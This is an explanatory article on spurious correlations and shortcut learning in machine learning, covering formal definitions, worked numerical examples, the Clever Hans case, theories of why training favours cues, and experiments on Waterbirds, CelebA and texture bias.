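# Spurious correlations in machine learning models and their failure when conditions change

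## What spurious correlations are and why they break when the environment changes

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in a model's training data but not reliably elsewhere. A model that learns this link can score very well in testing, then fail badly on data where the link has weakened or reversed. The usual example is a model that identifies cows by detecting grass. It labels most photographs of cows correctly because most of them show grass, but it gets a cow on a beach wrong. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list other names for the problem, including shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. Older writing calls it the Clever Hans effect.

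### Training, testing and distribution shift

In supervised training, developers collect examples that each pair an input (a photograph, a chest scan, a sentence) with the correct answer, or label. They then adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training examples but does not restrict how the model reaches its answers. As Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, someone who trains a classifier to separate water birds from land birds supplies pictures and labels but no definition of a water bird. The model may use any helpful feature, meaning anything about the input that could bear on the answer, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of the background or the presence of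 the word "never".

A model could in principle memorise its training examples and fail on any others. To detect this, developers keep a random part of the data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This is an in-distribution test, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. But a random split leaves the same regularities, such as cows standing on grass, in both parts of the data.

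An environment here means the conditions that generate the data, such as a hospital, a period or a market regime. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different environment than the training data.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between the two tests with a toy example, in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned location and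 ignored shape. At least three rules would have passed the in-distribution test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). *Shortcuts*, a popular account in The Gradient by some of the same researchers, points out that location and shape were equally valid solutions given the training set-up, so people had no grounds to expect the network to choose shape, and expect it only because they would choose it themselves.

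### The formal definition

P(label | feature) is the probability of each label given the feature. A feature is core if this probability is the same in all the environments of interest. A cue is a feature that predicts the label well in the training data but for which this probability differs between at least two of those environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) states the idea as two conditions: the distribution of the label given the core (or "invariant") features is the same in every environment, while the distribution of the spurious features given the core ones changes in at least one.

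The phrase "of interest" is needed because, as Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, no correlation survives in every conceivable environment, since one can always imagine data in which it fails. If core features had to hold up everywhere, there would be none. Someone therefore has to specify which hospitals, years or kinds of photograph the model should cope with, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do.

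Data from one environment therefore cannot settle whether a feature is spurious. *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which each artificial input contains 60 stable features and 60 spurious ones, all with the same signal strength, noise and frequency of appearing. The stable features always point to the right label. The spurious features' correlation with the label is 0.9, 0.5, 0 or −0.5, depending on the environment, and everything else, including the individual random draws, is identical across the four environments. The two kinds of feature differ only in whether their relationship with the label changes with the environment.

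Such a link usually changes because it depends on something other than what the developer wants the model to recognise. Steinmann and colleagues separate two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. Water birds spend more time on water, so their photographs contain more of it. This link weakens when the model is applied to exceptions, or in a place where the birds live differently. Other spurious correlations come from the way people gathered the data. If the only photographer who signed his pictures happened to shoot water birds, his signature predicts "water bird" only in that collection. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. For a model that should identify habitats, the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious cue.

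### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and each input has two features, a cue and a core feature. The cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training environment but only 10% of the time in a new environment. The core feature agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. For a given label, the two features' errors are independent, so multiplying the probabilities gives the share of cases in which both features agree with the label, only the cue does, only the core feature does, or neither does.

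| What the two features indicate | Training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 80.75% | 8.5% |
| Cue correct, core feature wrong | 14.25% | 1.5% |
| Cue wrong, core feature correct | 4.25% | 76.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.75% | 13.5% |

In training, the two features disagree in 18.5% of cases, and in those cases the cue is right about 77% of the time. The most accurate predictor therefore follows the cue when they disagree, and because the features otherwise give the same answer, its predictions always match the cue. It scores 95% in training and about 95% on any random held-out split. A model that used only the core feature would score 85% and look worse.

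In the new environment the predictor that follows the cue scores 10%, far below a coin toss. The core feature still gives 85%.

How well the cue-follower performs depends on the size of the shift. Its accuracy in any environment equals the rate at which the cue agrees with the label there, so it beats the core feature as long as that rate stays above 85%. A developer who tested the model in a slightly different environment, where the cue agreed 90% of the time, would still see it outperform the core feature and might reasonably conclude that it was robust. The model's confidence would not reveal the problem either. In training, when both features point the same way, the answer is right 99% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would assign it 99% confidence. In the new environment, the model would still assign such answers 99% confidence, although they are right only about 39% of the time.

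The cue is still useful in the new environment. Someone who knew that the correlation had reversed could score 90% by predicting the opposite of what the cue indicated. The trained model fails because it applies the old relation to data in which a different one holds.

In this example, the model relies on the cue because it predicts the training labels better than the core features do. A model can also rely on a cue that is the worse predictor. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies what it treats as one of the most canonical cases, in which the core features predict the training labels perfectly and the cue predicts them imperfectly, but the model may still rely on the cue. Why a model would learn to use the worse predictor is a separate question, which concerns which patterns are easy to learn.

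### Overfitting, and associations that a model ignores

Relying on a spurious correlation is a different fault from overfitting in the strict sense and needs a different remedy, though people often call any failure on new data "overfitting". A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its particular training examples. Held-out examples lack those patterns, so a model that does well on the training data fails the in-distribution test. A larger training set reduces the problem. Geirhos and colleagues use this test to distinguish overfitting from shortcuts, their word for decision rules that rest on spurious correlations. A shortcut passes the in-distribution test and fails only out of distribution.

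Collecting more data from the same source does not stop a model from relying on a spurious correlation. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this with two hidden quantities that both contribute to an outcome. One input measures the first quantity, with some noise, in the same way everywhere. The other measures the second quantity, but its sign flips between environments. A predictor trained in the ordinary way in the first environment used both inputs and did well there. In the second environment, its mean squared error was about 18 times its training error, and this ratio did not fall as the training sample grew. The factor of 18 is specific to this small artificial case, but the failure to shrink is general, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the relation in the first environment.

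A correlation in the data can be confused with a model's use of it. Steinmann and colleagues place the spurious correlation in the dataset and the shortcut in the model. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never turns into shortcuts. A model's actual use of a feature is called reliance, meaning the degree to which changing that feature, with all else fixed, changes the model's output.

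*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether language classifiers rely on correlations in their training data. It examines MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the word "never" appears, the odds that the label is "contradiction" are 2.86 times what they otherwise are, but a model trained on MNLI may not use that correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the trained classifier's probabilities changed. Of ten patterns, nine affected the predictions of BERT, an older language model, and only six affected those of RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same task. The contradiction patterns that BERT exploited did not affect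 RoBERTa. The same procedure found no exploited patterns in sentiment classifiers.

However, it is hard to change one pattern in a sentence "with all else fixed". When several patterns occurred together, the rewriting step removed them all by default, so some of the effect credited to one pattern may come from the others. The difference between the two models is harder to dismiss, since a list of correlations in MNLI would have been the same for both.

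### Clever Hans

A horse named Hans is the best-documented early case of a learner relying on a cue. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who appeared to add, read, spell and name musical notes, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. Thousands of people watched, including trainers of trick animals, and nobody spotted a signal. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which persuaded many sceptics. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, found no trickery.

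The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, described in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). He varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which no demonstration had done. Shown number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials when the questioner could see the card and in 8% when nobody present could. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear without hearing the other's. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they knew both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

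So Hans needed something from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that it was visual. He got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and trunk very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose, which let him produce answers at will, and by suppressing them, which made Hans fail.

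In machine learning terms, the head movement was the cue and the arithmetic was the core feature. Hans's public successes all came in in-distribution tests, even when the sums and questioners were new, because the questioner still knew the answer. Pfungst also recorded the effect of what would now count as a natural distribution shift: Hans became less accurate as the light faded towards evening.

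Even a sound test could mislead if it was carried out badly. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans answered 72% of those trials correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans did not need to see, and a Berlin newspaper did report that he still answered correctly with blinders on.

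Geirhos and colleagues recount a similar story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour but were in fact smelling the paint. The story rests on a personal communication about events decades earlier. Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that, despite Pfungst's work, studies without proper controls against accidental cueing still get through peer review.

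In a story often told in machine learning, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks and later discovers that it has learned to spot cloudy weather. The story is almost certainly a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions, in which the network detects the weather, the angle of the shadows, or how the film was developed, and finds no original source for any of them. The most likely origin is a speculative question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked at a conference in the 1960s.

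### Several senses of "spurious"

Statisticians have long used "spurious" for a correlation that is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), because the feature is irrelevant to the task (104), because using it does harm (80), or because a human would not use it (53). Some gave more than one reason.

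The senses of "spurious" often coincide, but not always. They coincide when a model predicts pneumonia from a metal marker that hospital staff placed on the X-ray. The marker is irrelevant to the lungs, it misleads the model at other hospitals, no doctor would go by it, and patients could suffer.

Bell and Wang note that the brightness of the night sky correlates with the height of the tide because the phase of the moon governs both. Brightening the sky would not change the tide, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious. But the correlation is very stable, and a model that used moonlight to predict tides might do quite well. Under the definition based on environments, moonlight would be a core feature wherever the correlation holds.

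A stable correlation can still cause harm. Online abuse disproportionately targets minorities, so mentions of a minority group predict toxic content and probably will continue to. A filter that relies on this correlation will penalise members of these groups for harmless posts about themselves. Testing the filter in more environments may never expose the problem, because its average accuracy can hold steady while these groups bear more of the errors.

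Whether a person would rely on the same feature is, if anything, a worse guide to whether a correlation is spurious. Geirhos and colleagues report that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape, and that some use patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Texture is highly informative in standard image collections, even if it seems a strange way to recognise a cat, and whether it fails depends on the images the model is later used on. In medicine, people may want a model that detects what doctors miss.

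Features that look sensible can be unstable predictors. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) tests for this by splitting a dataset into regimes and checking whether the same value of a feature goes with the same outcome in each. In traffic data, the link with cloud cover shifted only mildly between regimes, while the link with hourly rainfall, which seems the more sensible predictor, shifted more. The paper also simulates an oscillating body whose acceleration is set to depend on both its position and its velocity. The association with position stayed fairly steady, but the association with velocity changed in size and even in sign, although velocity is a real cause of the acceleration.

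## Theories of why training favours a cue over the core feature

In the earlier worked example, the model followed the cue because the cue was the better predictor in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because trained classifiers rely on the background to tell water birds from land birds even though the bird's shape is enough. Researchers have proposed several reasons why ERM might rely on a cue even when the core feature alone would classify every example correctly. Most of their proofs cover only linear models or simplified networks, such as those with a single hidden layer, and the evidence for the networks used in practice comes from experiments.

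### A maximum-margin example

Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1, and every training input is the pair (y, 3y). The first number is the core feature and the second is the cue. A linear classifier multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the sum. Many pairs of weights classify this training data perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the cue.

The training procedure determines which pair the model ends up with. The standard procedure, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent with the usual loss functions (formulas that measure error) moves towards the maximum-margin classifier. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every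 example a margin of at least 1.

In this case those weights are (0.1, 0.3). They give each example a margin of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and their squares add up to 0.1. A classifier that used only the core feature would need a weight of 1, so its sum of squares would be ten times as large. The cue needs a smaller weight to produce the same margin because its values are three times as large as the core feature's.

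If the cue flips sign in a new environment, the inputs become (y, −3y). The score is then 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, so every prediction is wrong, even though the core feature alone would still classify every example correctly.

The failure depends on the scale of the cue. If the cue's size is B instead of 3, the score after the flip is y(1 − B²)/(1 + B²), which has the wrong sign only when B is greater than 1. But B doesn't affect how well the cue predicts the label.

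The failure also depends on the cue never being wrong in training. Adding one training example of the form (y, −3y) changes the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 to (1, 0), so the classifier ignores the cue. Real datasets contain many such exceptions, like cows on beaches, but models trained on them still rely on cues.

### Geometric skew and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set out to explain this. They restricted themselves to tasks that ought to be easy, using five conditions that each rule out a simpler explanation:

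- The core feature predicts the label perfectly.
- The core feature has the same distribution in every environment.
- Among examples with the same label, the cue is independent of the core feature.
- The cue takes only two values in training.
- The input lists the cue and the core feature separately, so the model need not disentangle them.

The simplest task with a spurious cue has a core feature equal to the label y and a cue that matches y with probability p. If the cue disagrees with the label in some training examples, the maximum-margin classifier gives the cue no weight, however strong the correlation.

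The result changed with real images. The task was to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9, with an added two-valued "colour" as the cue. The maximum-margin classifier was computed and then tested with the colours reversed, and its accuracy was lower when the correlation in training had been stronger. Training would end at this classifier after infinite time, so unfinished training could not explain the drop.

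Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this reliance on the cue to geometric skew. Some digits are harder to classify than others, and a classifier needs larger weights to give the hard ones a margin of 1. In their measurements, these weights grow with the number of examples. Without the cue, the majority of examples, in which the cue agrees with the label, would therefore need larger weights on the core feature than the small minority of exceptions. The solution with the smallest overall weights uses the cue to classify most of the majority and keeps the core weights just large enough for the minority.

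For example, suppose the majority examples are (0.2y, y) and the exceptions are (y, −y), where y is the label (±1), the first value is the core feature and the second is the cue. The core feature's sign always matches the label, but a classifier that used it alone would need a weight of 5, whose square is 25, to reach a margin of 1 on the majority examples. The maximum-margin classifier minimises the sum of squared weights at that margin, so it uses both features, with weights (5/3, 2/3) and a sum of squares of about 3.2. If the cue then flips on the majority examples, their score becomes y/3 − 2y/3 = −y/3, and the classifier gets them all wrong.

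For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the cue's weight. The bounds depend on the ratio of the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone to the size needed for the whole dataset. As this ratio approaches zero, the cue's weight approaches 1, which is large enough that flipping the cue turns a margin of 1 into −1. As the ratio approaches 1, the cue's weight shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the weights grow with sample size. The researchers suspect that this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but they don't prove it.

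The second mechanism, statistical skew, arises because real training stops after a finite time. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label. In the simplest task, this average is 1 for the core feature and (2p − 1)B for the cue, or 0.8 if p is 0.9 and B is 1. The model therefore gives the cue weight from the first step. Later steps would remove that weight, but they shrink as the model classifies the examples more confidently.

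Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's contribution falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the ratio reached after 1,000 steps would require training to 1,000,000 steps. The ratio also includes a factor that rises with p and is zero when the cue and the label are uncorrelated. The proof assumes a linear classifier, an exponential loss, continuous-time gradient descent and data without geometric skew.

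One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by using two copies of a set of images, with an added cue that agreed with the label in one copy and opposed it in the other. The first copy was then repeated until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Repeating an example adds no new point for the classifier to separate, so this created a statistical skew without a geometric one. A fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on photographs both became more vulnerable to changes in the cue than the same networks trained on equal numbers of the two copies.

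Linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the cue when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim this for deep networks, which they expect to fail in many other ways. Their geometric explanation of failures in ResNets extends the linear proof informally.

### Simplicity bias

In a nonlinear model, some features are also simpler to use than others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold on the feature separates the labels, and several if positive and negative examples alternate in bands along it. The paper's example is telling white swans from bears. Colour is simple but fails on polar bears, while shape is more complex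 and almost always works.

A network with one hidden layer, trained on one threshold feature and one three-band feature that both predict the label perfectly, provably relies almost entirely on the threshold feature. Its weights on the banded feature barely move from their random starting values. This result goes against the maximum-margin account, since a large-margin network would use both features equally. It holds even when the threshold feature separates the labels by a much narrower gap.

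They also tested deeper networks. To measure a network's reliance on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the examples and checked whether the predictions changed. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, shuffling the simple feature reduced a network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. The complex features were not too hard to learn, because networks trained without the simple feature learned them perfectly well. In another test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and both parts indicated the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photograph alone.

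Shah and colleagues also found that a network can rely on a cue even when better predictors are available. They trained networks on data in which a simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were always right. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the in-distribution test, instead of the possible 100%. An extensive search over training settings did not fix this.

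These datasets are artificial, and applying the results to real cues depends on the hypothesis that real cues tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but they too prove the bias only for networks with one hidden layer.

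### Gradient starvation

A network might never learn a complex feature because a simpler one has already removed the error that would have driven the learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example's influence on training is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answers. This probability is 0.5 when the model is undecided between two labels. Once a cue has made the model 99% sure of the right label, the probability falls to 0.01, so the example has one fiftieth of its earlier influence and provides very little signal for learning its other features.

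*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates how learning a cue can stop a network from learning the core feature, using the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer right by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors that would push it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it needs to do so.

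The paper formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. It proves that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and the training data couple them. The proof covers a task with two labels and a network so wide that it behaves like a linear function of its weights. In an experiment with an ordinary small network, shifting the data slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the two classes, made the network ignore a feature it had previously used.

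The paper also tests a training penalty called spectral decoupling, which discourages very confident outputs so that the network keeps learning weaker features. One test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test data, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The network trained with the penalty still used colour when the digits were missing, but it had also learned their shapes.

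This experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was the better predictor in training, so any accurate model would have relied on it. A test on photographs of celebrities has less of this problem because the task was to recognise blond hair, which is visible in the picture. The cue was gender, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group, meaning the combination of hair colour and gender on which the model was least accurate. Worst-group accuracy was 83.2% with a version of the penalty tuned separately for each hair colour.

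### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that the other theories tend to treat as one. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data that let them vary each property independently. They then compared the trained model's reliance on the cue with that of the statistically optimal classifier, because the optimal classifier may itself use the cue to some extent.

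When the cue and the core feature each predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the cue was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a ResNet also relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. This may partly explain why image models use backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with substituted backgrounds, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made classifiers better at recognising the bird when the bird and background conflicted.

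Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, whereas the linear classifier in the maximum-margin example favoured the cue because of its scale. The results differ because the data did. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlapped, so there was a single best set of weights, and enlarging a feature would only shrink its weight to match. In the maximum-margin example, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the preference for small weights determines which one is chosen.

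They also give a proof for very wide networks with one hidden layer. By their measure, linear networks have no bias, while networks with ReLU units (a common nonlinear component) favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof replaces the exact formula for the network with a quadratic approximation, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative. The proof is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

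Predictivity and availability are hard to separate outside controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label rose. The measure could miss a cue that the model learned later than another, so a low score doesn't show that a cue is harmless.

### Larger models and minority groups

An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that such models can do worse than smaller models on minority groups while doing better on average. On the blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the smallest network and below 40% for the networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 73.4% for the best small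 model and at most 57.6% for the models that fitted all the training data.

In these experiments, training gave extra weight to examples from small groups so that each group counted equally. With ordinary ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. The experiments therefore show that large models lose the benefit of reweighting, not that size makes ordinary training worse.

One explanation is that following the cue can require less memorisation. Suppose that, in a set of 3,000 training examples, the cue contradicts the label in 300 and the core feature is too noisy to determine the label in 600. A model has to memorise 300 examples if it follows the cue and 600 if it follows the core feature. Memorising takes larger weights, so a preference for small weights favours the cue. A small model can't memorise the 300 exceptions, so it has to use the core feature if errors on them count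 for more in training. A large model can memorise them, and counting those errors more heavily then makes no difference to the final classifier.

Sagawa and colleagues prove this for a linear model with many added noise features, which it can use to memorise training examples. When exceptions to the cue make up no more than about one example in 2,000 and the cue is much less noisy than the core feature, worst-group accuracy is at most one third. A model without the noise features can score above three quarters. The argument assumes a noisy core feature, so it doesn't explain failures on tasks where the core feature is always right. It predicts that discarding majority examples should help, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. On the blond-hair task, a large model trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% worst-group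 accuracy.

Later work found no general harm from increasing model size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of several image and language networks trained with ordinary ERM. Larger models never did meaningfully worse on the group with the lowest accuracy, and pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and on the MNLI sentence pairs. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical analysis of regression with two groups, concludes that increasing model size generally improves or stabilises performance on the minority group. The harm that Sagawa and colleagues found seems to depend on the training objective and the data, and none of these studies tested models close to the size of today's large language models.

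### Why data from one environment cannot identify the cue

A better training procedure might remove any of these biases, but it still could not identify which feature is the cue using data from only one environment. This limit applies to models of every size and kind, and it can be proved by comparing two hypothetical worlds.

In both worlds, the two labels are equally common and each input has two features, U and V. In the training environment, each feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and for a given label their errors are independent. The worlds differ only in what happens in a new environment:

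| | U agrees with the label | V agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both worlds | 90% | 90% |
| New environment, world A | 90% | 10% |
| New environment, world B | 10% | 90% |

In world A, U is the core feature and V is the cue. In world B, they swap roles. The training distribution is the same in both worlds, so no number of training examples can show which feature is core. A model that predicts from U scores 90% in world A's new environment and 10% in world B's.

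A cleverer rule would not avoid this, because every possible rule has accuracies in the two new environments that add up to exactly 100%. In either environment, U and V point to the same label in 18% of cases, and that label is right half the time. In the other 82%, a rule that gains accuracy in one environment by following U loses the same amount in the other.

An in-distribution test would not help either, since a model can score better on it by using the cue, as in the earlier worked example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious correlation can reduce error on new data from the training environment.

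To identify the core feature, a learner needs something besides these data, such as examples from a second environment or outside knowledge about which feature is stable. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for relations that hold across several training environments, need each example to be labelled with its environment. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that learning stable features without environment labels is impossible unless the learner has further assumptions or information.

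The identification argument also limits what a cure for gradient starvation could achieve. Even if a network learns both chess and red arrows, the book contains no information about which to follow when they disagree. In the coloured-digit experiment, the researchers chose the training settings with access to the test environment, which is the kind of outside information a learner needs under this argument.

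### Whether simpler models are safer

Some of these results seem to favour simple models. Hermann and colleagues found less bias in linear models, and Sagawa and colleagues got better worst-group accuracy from small models when they reweighted the data. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out when a linear model should do better in a new environment if the task is to predict a number.

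They assume that the best possible prediction in each environment is the sum of a linear part, which stays the same, and a nonlinear part, which may change. An ideal flexible model learns both parts in the training environment, while an ideal linear model learns only the linear part. In the new environment, the linear model's error comes from leaving out the new nonlinear part, and the flexible model's error from the difference between the old and new nonlinear parts.

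Suppose the nonlinear part keeps its form but shrinks to a fraction c of its former strength. Apart from noise that affects both models equally, the linear model's squared error is then proportional to c² and the flexible model's to (1 − c)². If c is 0.3, these are 0.09 and 0.49, so the linear model is more accurate. If c is 0.8, they are 0.64 and 0.04, so the flexible model is much more accurate. The errors are equal when c is 0.5. The general result has the same threshold, but replaces c with a measure of how far the old nonlinear part still points in the same direction as the new one.

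The proof also requires the inputs to have the same distribution in both environments, and it measures performance by average squared error. It assumes both models are learned without error. With limited data, a flexible model will often have the larger estimation error, which would favour the linear model over a wider range. The paper reports no new experiments, and its result does not cover classification.

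The most restrictive assumption is that the linear part stays the same. If the unstable relation is linear, a linear model learns it too, as in the maximum-margin example. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real cues tend to be simple, and if they are right, this would be common. In such cases, restricting the model to simple rules would exclude the complex core feature and keep the cue. Lin and colleagues accept that linear models remain vulnerable to linear cues, and recommend choosing a model's complexity by testing it on whole environments held out from training, such as another hospital or a later period.

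## Experiments with known cues in image classifiers and game-playing agents

Researchers can rarely prove from ordinary data that a particular cue caused a particular failure. When a model fails at a new hospital, for example, the scanners, the patients and much else differ from those at the old one. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a cue, correlating it with the label in the training data, and testing the trained model on data that lack the correlation but are otherwise as similar as possible. If accuracy falls, reliance on the cue caused the fall. These experiments can't show how many cues a model picks up from ordinary data, because the experimenters already knew which cue to test.

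*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes the problem for game-playing agents in a way that also applies to classifiers. Let α be the share of training cases in which the cue and the core feature require different behaviour, and β the share of such cases after conditions change. A model is most likely to learn the cue when α is close to 0, and doing so causes the most damage when β is close to 1.

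### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (forests). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background, so α is 0.05. In the test set, each kind is split equally between the two backgrounds, so β is 0.5.

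The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. The other group sizes below follow from the 95% split.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

The cue in CelebA, the source of the blond-hair task described earlier, occurs naturally in the data. Of the dataset's 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

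Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on each dataset with ERM:

| | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |

The averages look good partly because they weight each group by its share of the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 98.1% with the training weights and 88.1% with all four groups weighted equally, and its worst-group accuracy was 70.7%. On CelebA, the three figures were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

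In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images even in the worst group. They had memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

Average accuracy also hid large differences between training runs. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, a network trained with ERM scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Its average was only 3.5 points below that of the fully trained network, but its worst-group accuracy was 53 points lower.

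Waterbirds provides better causal evidence than CelebA because the researchers chose its backgrounds. A waterbird on land should therefore differ from a waterbird on water only in the background. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, shade or lighting, so the CelebA result doesn't prove that gender alone caused the errors. A smaller problem is that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses a version with corrected labels.

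### Texture and shape

Researchers can also learn which cues a model picked up from ordinary data by testing it on inputs where the cues conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In most photographs, texture and shape indicate the same object, since a cat-shaped object usually has cat fur. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which texture and shape indicated different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks had correctly classified every source picture, so they could recognise each texture and each object separately.

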